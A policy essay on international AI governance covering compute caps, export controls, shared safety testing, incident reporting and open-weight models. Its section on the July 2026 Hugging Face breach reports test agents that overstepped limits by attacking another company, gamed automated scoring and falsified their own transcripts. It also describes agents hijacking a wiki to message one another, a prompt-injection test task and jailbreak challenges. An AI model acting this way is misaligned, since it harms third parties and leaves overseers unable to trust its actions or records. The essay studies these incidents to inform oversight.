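Preparedness, which covers safety research as well as society's ability to cope, is the only condition that scores high on accuracy, but it is hard to define how much is enough. Finke describes an AI system that testers attacked for 3,000 hours without getting harmful answers to all ten test questions. In an open challenge, several people got harmful answers to all ten within five days. A treaty that relaxed its limit based on the first result would have done so too soon. An absence of incidents is easier to observe, but someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident on purpose, and good behaviour by small models is weak evidence of how larger ones will behave.

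Finke therefore recommends a combination. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. These would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. This gives researchers time to learn what matters, but it seems to favour any state that wants the cap gone, since that state could refuse every proposal and wait. Requiring a majority vote to end the cap would reduce this problem, though fewer states might sign.

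A member could also leave early, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events threatened its interests. Finke chose this period by imagining a state outside the agreement that obtains enough chips to train at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. Members would need to be free to respond before that state caught up. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, while the fastest planned at gigawatt scale will take 12. If the notice period were longer than four months, a member could still be bound by the limit when its new rival was already training. Roughly seven in ten of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had longer notice periods.

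This assumes that members notice the construction immediately. If they took two months to notice it, they would still be bound for two months after the rival's data centre was ready. Reliable monitoring of chips outside the agreement would reduce the need for the short period. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

Scher and colleagues set the notice period at 12 months because they worry more about the state that leaves. During that year, it would have to surrender or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, and other members could still attack it later if it tried to build superintelligence. Few governments would agree to this. But with four months' notice and no such condition, a withdrawal could start a race, especially if the state that left had kept its chips and staff ready.

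### Export controls

A government can restrict other countries' compute without their agreement. The latest American rule extends controls on chip sales to remote use. Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, which gave them computing power without having to import the chips. Since 19 November 2026, advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies have required an American licence, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

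Controls like these are much quicker to put in place than a treaty and need no inspectors in China, which helps explain why chip distribution scored lower in Dennis and colleagues' test of what to internationalise. They also seem to have some effect, since Chinese labs have much less compute. But they limit only the buyer, so an American company could still train a model of any size. They therefore can't replace a cap for anyone who fears an accident at the leading developer. The best safety argument for them is that they could widen the leader's margin. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a leader with a wide margin has less reason to cut corners, although nothing obliges it to use that margin for safety.

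Smuggling and distillation weaken the controls. The controls also give China a strong reason to make its own chips, in factories that foreign inspectors cannot enter, which would make a later agreement harder to check. But Washington could offer to relax the controls in return for inspections. The draft treaty contains a version of this bargain, in which members could buy chips under supervision and non-members generally could not. Washington's offer will lose value as Chinese chips improve.

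### States without chips

Most countries would have little say in the draft agreement. The Executive Council would start with two members, decide who else could join, and amend the treaty without a vote by the other countries, which could only send it recommendations. A Kenyan university with 24 H100s would have to move them to a monitored facility under a rule that Kenya's government could not change. If Kenya refused to join, it would lose access to new chips, and it could still face protective actions if other states believed that someone there was developing superintelligence.

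Scher and colleagues argue that this arrangement is realistic because the two powers lead in AI, an agreement would fail without both of them, and a small council can change the rules quickly when the technology changes. They would allow other states with particular influence to join the Council. They expect countries to sign willingly once they understand the danger, encouraged by benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure. Their argument is partly persuasive, since a council of 190 states would struggle to lower a threshold in time.

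The need to act quickly can justify giving a few states control over technical limits, but not over everything else. Decisions about how to share permitted compute, or when to end the cap, are slower and affect every country. Finke's plan is fairer here because its members would have to agree on the conditions for relaxing the limit. There are also practical reasons to share power. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, yet the draft would handle it through a side arrangement like the one that lets the IAEA inspect Taiwan's nuclear sites. The Netherlands, the home of ASML, would have no guaranteed seat either. With this much control over the chip supply, both could reasonably demand a vote before letting inspectors into their factories.

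## Shared safety tests, release standards and incident reports

Countries can cooperate on AI safety by testing models with common methods, setting similar conditions for releasing them, and telling one another when something goes wrong. None of this requires a ban on training, and a developer whose model passes the tests can carry on, so governments give up much less than they would under a cap on compute. But they have to agree on a lot of detail, because a test result from one country is of little use in another unless both know what it measures.

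### Accepting another country's tests

If Britain and Japan both required developers to test new models for the ability to attack computer networks, each developer would have to go through the process twice. A mutual acceptance agreement would avoid this, because Japan would treat a British result as if its own institute had produced it. Makers of electrical goods already have a similar arrangement. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes how the International Electrotechnical Commission has testing bodies review one another's work and forbids countries to duplicate tests.

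Britain and Japan would need a common definition of the threat. Japan might call Kimi K3 dangerous because it completed a simulated network attack once in ten attempts, while Britain might worry only about a model that succeeds most of the time. They would also have to agree on test conditions, such as the model version, the number of attempts, the available tools and how hard the testers try to get the model's best performance. A model with its safeguards switched off may do things that the public version refuses, so every report should state which one the testers used.

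Access is harder to arrange because developers usually decide who may test their models, and some safety questions require examining a model's inner workings. A government may not want a foreign agency to examine its leading company's unreleased model that closely. One solution is for the home country's institute to run the tests while foreign experts check the code and logs, and perhaps watch a few tests being rerun. This protects the weights, but the foreign experts have to trust that the model tested is the one the company will release.

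Testers also have to decide what to publish. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's AI safety institute favours openness about a test's purpose and methods but would withhold sensitive chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber test data, as well as ways to get around safeguards. These could help attackers, and a test loses its value if the questions end up in a model's training data. Partner governments would therefore need a confidential version of the report.

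A country can accept another country's measurement without making the same decision. Japan, for example, could accept Britain's score for a model and still require stronger safeguards before release.

### What the joint tests found

The main group working on common methods is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name a year later, when the United Kingdom became its coordinator.

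The network has published three joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in late 2024, in which they each ran the same public tests on Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. They chose easy tests because they wanted to compare methods, not to learn about the model. *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2024) gives the scores they each obtained.

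| Test | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, at first | 89.9% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| School mathematics, after debugging | 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Reading comprehension | 77.5% | 73.3% | 82.7% |

The mathematics scores differed because the institutes' software read the model's answers differently and set different limits on their length, which the institutes discovered only by sharing their code and logs. The reading comprehension scores differed because the American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent more time improving its prompt, while the other two teams used basic prompts. Both approaches are valid. A basic prompt shows what a casual user would get, while a carefully designed one comes closer to what a determined user could get, which matters more in a test for dangerous abilities.

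Differences this small could change a legal decision. If a law required extra safeguards for any model scoring 95% or more, Llama would have needed them in Singapore and the United States but not in Britain, even after the debugging. The British score had a margin of error of 0.6 points, so it could have fallen on either side of the threshold. An agreement on mutual acceptance should therefore require more testing when a score is close to a threshold.

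In early 2025 the network tested how well safeguards work in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the exercise, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), by Australia's Department of Industry. Singapore ran the safety tests in ten languages, and Kenyan staff assessed the answers in Kiswahili. They found that models sometimes answered a harmful request with a disclaimer and then gave part of the instructions anyway.

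The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise's two parts, a Singapore-led test of fraud and leaks of sensitive information and a British-led test of cyber skills. In the Singapore-led part, two unnamed models each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with hidden instructions to send the user's money to a stranger.

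The larger, closed model passed 46% of the tasks on average, with scores ranging from about 33% to 57% depending on the language. The smaller, open-weight model averaged 23%. These results are better evidence of how hard agents are to test than of how dangerous the two models were, because the institutes ran each test only once and a model could also fail by refusing a harmless task or doing it badly. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed because the agent could not carry them out.

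Two other AI models marked the same work. One disagreed with the human markers in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The AI judges were usually more lenient than people. In one task, an agent was asked to move money from stolen accounts, and both AI judges classified the request as harmless. A country that accepted foreign scores from an AI judge could therefore overestimate how safe a model is in the country's own language.

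Participation in a joint test does not always give a country the ability to run one. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined each institute's role in the three exercises and found that the leading institutes always ran the models. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise, but there is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of them. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. This would make the exercises slower, but without it, mutual acceptance would mean that some countries take other countries' results on trust.

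The network completed its first guidance on good testing practice in July 2026. The guidance covers how to choose tests, make results comparable, get a model's best performance and keep logs. The United States did not take part in the third exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no published joint exercise after it. The American and British test of Kimi K3 shows that two members can still work together quickly, but close allies have fewer secrets to protect from each other than most pairs of countries do.

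### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues propose judging countries as well as models. An International AI Organization would set minimum safety standards, then check whether each country had written them into law and could enforce them. It would certify the country, and the country's own regulator would deal with companies. Certified countries would refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell AI chips to those countries.

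If Brazil lost its certificate, for example, a Brazilian company could no longer sell its AI medical service in certified countries. The company would then have a commercial reason to press Brazil's government to improve its regulation. Trager and colleagues cite a study which found that international treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their economic and social aims.

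The organization could let each country choose its own laws, but the paper sketches one approach based on licences. Developers would need a licence to train or release a model above a certain size, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty sets its ceiling at the same number, but this approach would require an assessment instead of imposing a ban. Companies that use a lot of compute for training would need a licence too, as would data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A data centre could not rent compute to an unlicensed developer.

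The scheme has advantages for both strong and weak states. Domestic regulators, not foreign inspectors, would visit the leading laboratories, which should make it easier to protect trade secrets. Countries with few specialists could ask the international organization to monitor companies for them.

Each state would prefer to keep trading with an uncertified country and let others bear the cost of punishing it. Trager and colleagues therefore also suggest making enforcement of the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that a state that ignored them would risk losing its own certificate. But if a market as large as the United States left, every other member would have to choose between cutting trade with it and abandoning the rule, and the system might fail.

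### The comparison with aviation

The scheme borrows heavily from civil aviation. ICAO, the UN's aviation body, audits each country's oversight of its airlines and airports and publishes the results, but it can't punish anyone; national regulators do that. The US Federal Aviation Administration can ban airlines from operating in the United States if their home country's oversight doesn't meet ICAO standards. China accepts foreign flight crew licences only if they meet those standards. Governments can also act on their own after an accident. In 2015, when an airliner crashed shortly after leaving Sharm el-Sheikh in Egypt, Britain stopped flights to and from the city.

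The comparison with aviation works less well for rival powers. All the big states want safe airliners, and none loses much if another country's planes become safer. With AI, a rival might use an inspection to learn how advanced a company's models are, which the company's government would want to keep secret. Trager and colleagues accept that these conflicting interests would make their proposed organization harder to run than ICAO, and they are unsure whether it should belong to the United Nations.

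AI is also harder to stop at a border. Officials can inspect an aircraft at the airport or turn it away, but a model can arrive as a download, and its work may be hidden inside other products. If engineers at a German carmaker used an uncertified model to write part of a braking system's code, a customs officer would have no obvious way to tell. Declarations and audits would help with large companies, but a ban on everything made with an uncertified model's help would be extremely hard to enforce.

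Aviation regulators also have decades of accident investigations behind their standards, while AI safety institutes are still finding out why they get different results from the same test. The scheme covers only civilian AI, so a government could avoid it by moving a risky project to its military. Trade restrictions would probably work against a small country that wanted to export AI services. They would be much weaker against the United States or China, since few countries could afford to give up trade with either.

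### The breach of Hugging Face

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with the usual cyber safeguards off. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents, including some based on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on an unreleased research model, and intended each to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents made contact with one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face that began on 11 July.

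METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked, although early accounts, including OpenAI's, said they wanted to steal the test answers. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. No one had told them to attack another company.

The agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done. METR found small false entries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. This is a serious problem for incident reporting because investigators rely on those records to find out what happened.

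Hugging Face had to clean up after an attack of more than 17,000 automated actions. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. At that stage it was unclear whether the agents had taken customer or partner data. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible.

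METR's investigation is good evidence of how the agents behaved. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI and obtained about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. The researchers had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments.

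METR's report contains much less about how OpenAI handled the incident. The agreed scope left out earlier incidents, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published version. METR wrote that, apart from cases noted in the report, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. But it acknowledged that when making some choices about how to write the report, it considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. An investigator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about that.

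### What to report, to whom and how fast

California and the European Union already require some incident reports. The European entries below combine the AI Act with a code of practice that OpenAI has signed.

| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Certain deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm, or deception by a model that shows greater catastrophic risk | "Serious incidents", with an unclear threshold |
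| Who receives the report | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | "Without undue delay"; under the code, five days for cyber breaches and 15 for serious harm |
| Confidentiality | Reports are exempt from the state's public records law | The EU can share information abroad under confidentiality agreements |

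Neither law clearly covered the Hugging Face breach. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that a California official told a state hearing the breach "did not meet the threshold". Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of the California law's four categories require actual harm. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company might need a long investigation to decide whether all those conditions apply, even though a report is meant to start such an investigation.

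In Europe, the duty to report applies to models on the market, but OpenAI said an unreleased model was mainly responsible for the breach. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that this breach was reportable, though future ones may not be. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (The Indian Express) reports that Anthropic's models also broke into other companies' systems, and that both companies informed the European Commission before going public.

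Arnold and Llerena would make companies report events that could change what governments know about the risks. These include surprising behaviour, advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and security failures, even if nobody was hurt and the model was only for internal use. Such a broad rule could overwhelm officials with minor reports, so Arnold and Llerena suggest keeping most reports short and saving heavier demands for the worst cases. Companies could also combine minor incidents into periodic reports.

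Under an international system, the developer could report an incident to its own government, which would then tell the governments of other affected countries. The victim should be able to report as well. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI traced it, so a regulator with Hugging Face's report could have asked the main developers to check whether any of their agents were responsible. Hugging Face told law enforcement, and an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. It is unclear whether those reports went to a body that could have connected them.

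A reporting deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident doesn't help if the developer never notices it. OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months in spring 2026 and made about 18,000 posts, using it to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers found them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI later sent the European Commission a report, but the Commission would not say when it received it. Regulators therefore also need reports from outsiders, and developers need to monitor their agents better.

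When a developer does know about an incident, it is reasonable to expect at least a short notice within a few days, and a full report once the developer has dealt with the immediate danger. For a breach like this one, the notice could cover when it happened, which systems were at risk and whether the agents were still active. The full report could cover how much freedom the agents had, any earlier warnings and what the developer had changed.

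Some details in incident reports have to stay secret for a while. Publishing an unrepaired software flaw would invite more attacks, and companies will say less if competitors can read their trade secrets. METR gave OpenAI a private report with more than 100 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30. Separate private and public reports would also work for governments, provided the public version let outsiders judge how serious the incident was. Allies could exchange the private version. The United States and China would probably have to start by sharing much less, such as the fact that an incident had occurred and which systems were at risk.

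Companies also need some protection when they report incidents. The European Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That should encourage honest reports as long as the penalty for concealing an incident is larger than the penalty for having one.

### Open-weight models

Open-weight release is the hardest case for international rules. If one country lets a company publish a model's weights, people everywhere can download them, even if their own governments object. A trade restriction might stop a foreign bank from using the model, but it would not stop a criminal gang.

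When a model stays on its developer's servers, a regulator can act on a bad test result or an incident report. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model in serious cases. It can also fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. OpenAI could obey such a request by cutting off European users. The publisher of an open-weight model could delete its own download page, but copies on other people's computers would keep working, and their owners could retrain them to remove the safeguards. Testers should therefore study a version without safeguards before the developer publishes the weights.

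Open release also has large benefits that cross borders. In the network's pilot, institutes in three countries each tested Llama. In the third joint test, France tried a new marking method on a model it hosted itself, and South Korea compared open-weight models of different sizes. Researchers who have a model's weights can study its inner workings and repeat a test years later, and the developer can't take the model away.

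That independence is especially valuable in poorer countries. Adan and colleagues looked at five African projects that measured what AI models can do and found that none had documented access to compute beyond the current project. Open weights don't provide chips, but they remove one form of dependence on foreign companies. They also help businesses like the start-up Polsia cut costs.

Because many of the benefits and harms fall abroad, a country that considers only its own interests can allow a release that harms the world or block one that would benefit it. Suppose releasing a model would bring the world benefits worth 100 and expected harm worth 150. If the developer's country would get 20 of the benefits and 10 of the harm, its government would allow the release even though the world would lose 50. Another model might bring benefits worth 100 and harm worth only 30. If the developer's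 country would get 10 of the benefits and 15 of the harm, its government might block a release that would leave the world 70 better off. An international rule that could only block releases would fix the first mistake but not the second.

Regulators should judge the release of an open-weight model by the harm it adds. If an equally capable model is already available to download, another one makes little difference to an attacker. This is a good argument for allowing most open-weight models, but it does not apply to the first model that gives the public a dangerous new ability. Regulators need up-to-date tests of existing open-weight models to tell the two cases apart.

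States could agree on precautions that fall short of a ban. A developer might offer a model through its own servers for a few months before publishing the weights, so that it could still withdraw the model if serious problems appeared. It could also warn governments about dangerous abilities so they have time to repair vulnerable systems. Open-weight models lag the best closed models by about half a year on cyber skills, so testing today's best closed model also gives a rough forecast of what anyone may be able to download after that time.

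These precautions depend on the governments of the countries where developers publish. A company that waits gives its competitors several months to attract users, and a government that wants its country's models to spread abroad may be unwilling to impose the delay. If one country with a leading developer refused, people everywhere could still download that developer's models. China would have to take part because the best open-weight models are Chinese.

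### Agreements among developers

Companies can agree on safety measures much faster than states can. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new term for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of controls for companies that train and deploy frontier models. The companies should monitor what their models can do and how the models behave, including whether they hack into other systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor should each check that these controls work. A committee of independent board members should oversee everyone involved and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

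The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The accord is a sensible response to the summer's incidents, which went beyond OpenAI. Anthropic had reported four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed an incident. An outside auditor could also examine how a company responded to a breach, which METR agreed to leave out of its investigation.

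The accord is weak on enforcement because it created no new legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. A company that skipped an audit would face criticism but no fine under the accord. All six signatories are American, so the accord does not cover Chinese developers or Europe's Mistral. It also gives foreign governments no right to see the auditors' findings, even though their citizens use the same models.

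The record on earlier promises is not encouraging. According to a Future of Life Institute review that KQED reported in July, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels. Competition probably explains part of this. All four, or their parent companies, then signed the accord.

A voluntary agreement is stronger when a law backs it. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the European AI Office documents about their summer incidents. The office considered them inadequate and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The AI Act allows fines for incomplete information, but some lawyers argue that its research exemption puts internal testing outside the office's authority.

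In August 2026, OpenAI urged California to tighten the AI safety law it had lobbied against the year before. Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who suggested that a stricter law might also help OpenAI by hindering competitors. Safety and competitive advantage are both plausible motives, and lawmakers can reduce the burden on competitors by applying the most expensive requirements only to the most capable models.

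The accord mentions that governments may eventually turn its measures into law. An American law could make the audits compulsory and punish companies that ignored the results. Other countries would still have to decide whether to trust the auditors, and would need to know what they had tested, under what conditions and with how much access.

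## How scientists agree on international research priorities

Many rules that states might adopt depend on unfinished research. For example, inspectors would like tamper-resistant chips, and safety institutes need tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested. There are far more research ideas than money or staff to pursue them, so scientists from different countries have tried to agree on which work should come first. Some look for a list that everyone can accept, while others score and rank the options.

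### Writing the Singapore Consensus

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists priorities that came out of a two-day meeting in Singapore in May 2026. It began as a draft that combined the *International AI Safety Report* with recent research agendas. The draft went to a 14-member steering committee and everyone attending the meeting, and written comments and in-person discussion led to several revisions. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed.

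The committee included Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and four members from Chinese universities and laboratories. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance contributed, as did officials from the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes. Nobody from CAISI, the American government's testing body, is listed as a contributor. Everyone took part as an individual, so the text does not commit their employers.

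A draft made from existing agendas favours subjects that already have supporters. The first edition of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann, Casper and colleagues, 2025) drew on agendas from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, among others. New ideas could still come in through comments on the draft, but only if a participant proposed them.

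The 2026 edition groups research into four areas.

| Area | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | How likely and how severe a harm could be | Comparing what people can do with and without a model's help |
| Development | Building a system that behaves as intended | Filtering weapons information out of training data |
| Control | Watching a finished system and stepping in when necessary | Keeping a model's written reasoning honest enough to monitor |
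| Societal resilience | Preparing society for failures and misuse | Repairing software flaws faster |

Some of the development research is about avoiding AGI. Casper and colleagues describe AGI as a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, and argue that a system high in all three is the hardest to control. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, is very good at one task but has little autonomy or generality, so it is easy to control. They suggest research on limiting what an agent can do in the outside world, removing a model's knowledge of dangerous subjects, and using a weaker model where a task doesn't need the strongest one.

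### What changed in 2026

The 2025 edition had an eight-member planning committee and participants from 11 countries. It covered only three research areas and treated societal resilience as part of control. Casper and colleagues made resilience a separate area because the growing number of incidents showed that prevention was not enough. They also added a companion report on AI agents, with ten principles such as giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

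They call three research priorities critical in light of the past year. One is preventing misuse and coping with it when prevention fails. AI models now outperform PhD-level experts on some tests of biological and chemical knowledge that could help an attacker. New models have also helped people find more than 11 times as many vulnerabilities in some critical software as before. This helps defenders only if they can repair the flaws before attackers use them, which explains the interest in faster repairs.

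Another priority is the safety of open-weight models, whose abilities are close to those of the best closed ones. Because users can remove outside filters, researchers want protections built into the model. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which filtering material about biological hazards out of the training data made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning it as methods applied after training did. The best methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model have held up for only a few hundred steps of retraining.

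The remaining priority is AI that resists oversight. When Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model's output mentioned being tested so often that Apollo concluded the results were not reliable evidence of how the model would really behave. Developers also increasingly use AI to supervise other AI, including in safety tests. If both models have the same faults, people may not notice that the supervision has failed.

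### A list without a ranking

The Consensus does not rank these three priorities against one another, and it lists dozens of other research directions. Casper and colleagues report a high level of agreement on the subjects but acknowledge that contributors disagreed about how to prioritise them. This is predictable when contributors write a document through rounds of comment. They have little reason to object to another group's subject on a long list, but a ranking would put some contributors' own work near the bottom.

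Without a ranking, people with very different aims can support the same text. Contributors to the 2025 Consensus included staff of OpenAI, which is trying to build AGI, and of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers later drafted a treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence. They could agree that the world needs better tests without agreeing on what to do with the results. A document that both groups accept is therefore unlikely to settle whether or when anyone should build AGI.

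The list comes with no funding and no obligations. Casper and colleagues describe it as "not a policy document" and hope it will inform research funding, technical standards and cooperation between countries. A government planning a large programme can use it to check for missing subjects, but it will be much less helpful to a foundation that can afford only two projects.

### The 2025 expert survey

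O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, tried to rank areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. Working with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, they divided this research into 105 areas. They invited 515 researchers to rate the areas they knew, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025.

Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statement on importance was that solving the area's main problems, and using the solutions, would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in damage. The statement on tractability was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues averaged the ratings for each statement and multiplied the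 two averages to get a "promise" score out of 25.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
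| Securing the software and hardware supply chain | 4.57 | 3.00 | 13.71 |
| Controlling access to models | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 |

The first four areas in the table are also the survey's top four. The last two show how much tractability matters. Experts considered controlling access as important as testing for deception, but doubted that spending $10 million on access would achieve much. O'Brien and colleagues suggest larger, multi-year programmes for such areas.

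The exact order is not very reliable. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and if one of them had given it a 4 instead of a 5, it would have dropped to third. O'Brien and colleagues left out 29 areas because too few people had rated them. Their list of the 15 most promising areas was meant to include only those averaging at least 4 for both importance and tractability, but two of the 15 averaged below 4 for tractability.

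People also rated different areas, usually ones close to their own work. All but one of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable. This result is less convincing if many of them were rating the field they had chosen as a career. The survey was anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues could not check for this bias.

Another weakness of the importance score is that it measures how sure experts are that an area matters, not how much it matters. Research that would prevent an accident killing 200 people could get the same score of 5 as research that would prevent human extinction.

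The broad pattern is more useful. Respondents preferred practical tests and monitoring to theory, and agreed most closely about the practical work. They also ranked three areas of research on groups of interacting agents seventh, eighth and eleventh. About 16 months after the survey closed, OpenAI's agents exchanged messages during a test, and hundreds of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Respondents had identified a real danger early, though this can't show whether seventh was the right rank.

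### How the scoring rule changes the order

Suppose a fund with $10 million is considering three projects. Theft-proof hardware for model weights scores 5 for importance but only 2 for tractability, because $10 million is too little to design new chips. Tests for dangerous abilities score 4 on both. A handbook on responding to incidents scores 3 for importance and 5 for tractability. If the fund had $200 million, the hardware's tractability would rise to 4 and the other scores would stay the same.

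| Scoring rule | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance only | Hardware (5) | Tests (4) | Handbook (3) |
| Tractability only, with $10 million | Handbook (5) | Tests (4) | Hardware (2) |
| Importance × tractability, with $10 million | Tests (16) | Handbook (15) | Hardware (10) |
| Importance × tractability, with $200 million | Hardware (20) | Tests (16) | Handbook (15) |

Each project ranks first under at least one rule, even though opinions of its importance stay the same. The last two rows differ only in the budget, so a small foundation and a large government could use the same formula and both be right to choose different projects.

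Multiplying ratings also assumes that the steps on the scale are equal. If each step up in importance meant ten times the benefit, the values for importance would be 1, 10 and 100 instead of 3, 4 and 5. With $10 million, the hardware would score 200, the tests 40 and the handbook 5. Experts who care mostly about the worst disasters may have a scale like this in mind, and a five-point survey can't show it.

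For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) interviewed specialists from industry, government and civil society and refined the results at a workshop. More than 20 experts took part and scored possible projects for importance and cost-effectiveness.

| Project | Rank by importance | Rank by cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | 1 | Not in the top six |
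| Sharing information about threats and incidents | 2 | 6 |
| Managing the risks of AI agents | 10 | 4 |
| Public collection of AI security guidance | Not in the top ten | 1 |
| Standards for expert attack tests | Not in the top ten | 2 |

Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) found that the most cost-effective projects were mostly basic tools that the field lacks, while the most important ones tended to need governments, large institutions or deep technical research. Irregular is a security company that employs three of the paper's authors and sells the kind of attack tests that ranked second for cost-effectiveness. The authors disclosed this conflict, and RAND, which helped to produce the paper, told its independent reviewers about it and asked them to look for bias. The attack tests' ranking still calls for caution because Irregular's researchers helped to design the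 interviews and the workshop.

Another way to collect expert opinion is the Delphi method, in which experts answer over several rounds and can usually see the others' answers before revising their own. MIT Sloan reports on a study that used it to rank the risks of AI. The experts chose dangerous capabilities, competitive pressures, weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power and false information as the risks most likely to cause the most severe harm within five years. Research priorities can't be read directly from this ranking, because even if competitive pressure is one of the worst problems, laboratories may have little to contribute to solving it.

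### What rivals can study together

A subject can be very important and still be a poor choice for international research. For example, the top item on Gekker and colleagues' importance list is a strategy for deterring foreign governments from stealing or sabotaging AI, and a country would be unlikely to develop that strategy with the governments it wants to deter.

Bucknall and colleagues looked at what a country risks when it works on AI safety with a geopolitical rival. They identify four dangers:

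- The work could make AI more capable everywhere. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, makes models safer but also more useful.
- It could help the rival more than the home country, for example by giving a lagging state access to the leader's knowledge.
- It could expose secrets. Researchers who want to know whether AI could attack a country's networks may need to know where those networks are weak.
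- It could give the rival a chance to do harm, such as hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software.

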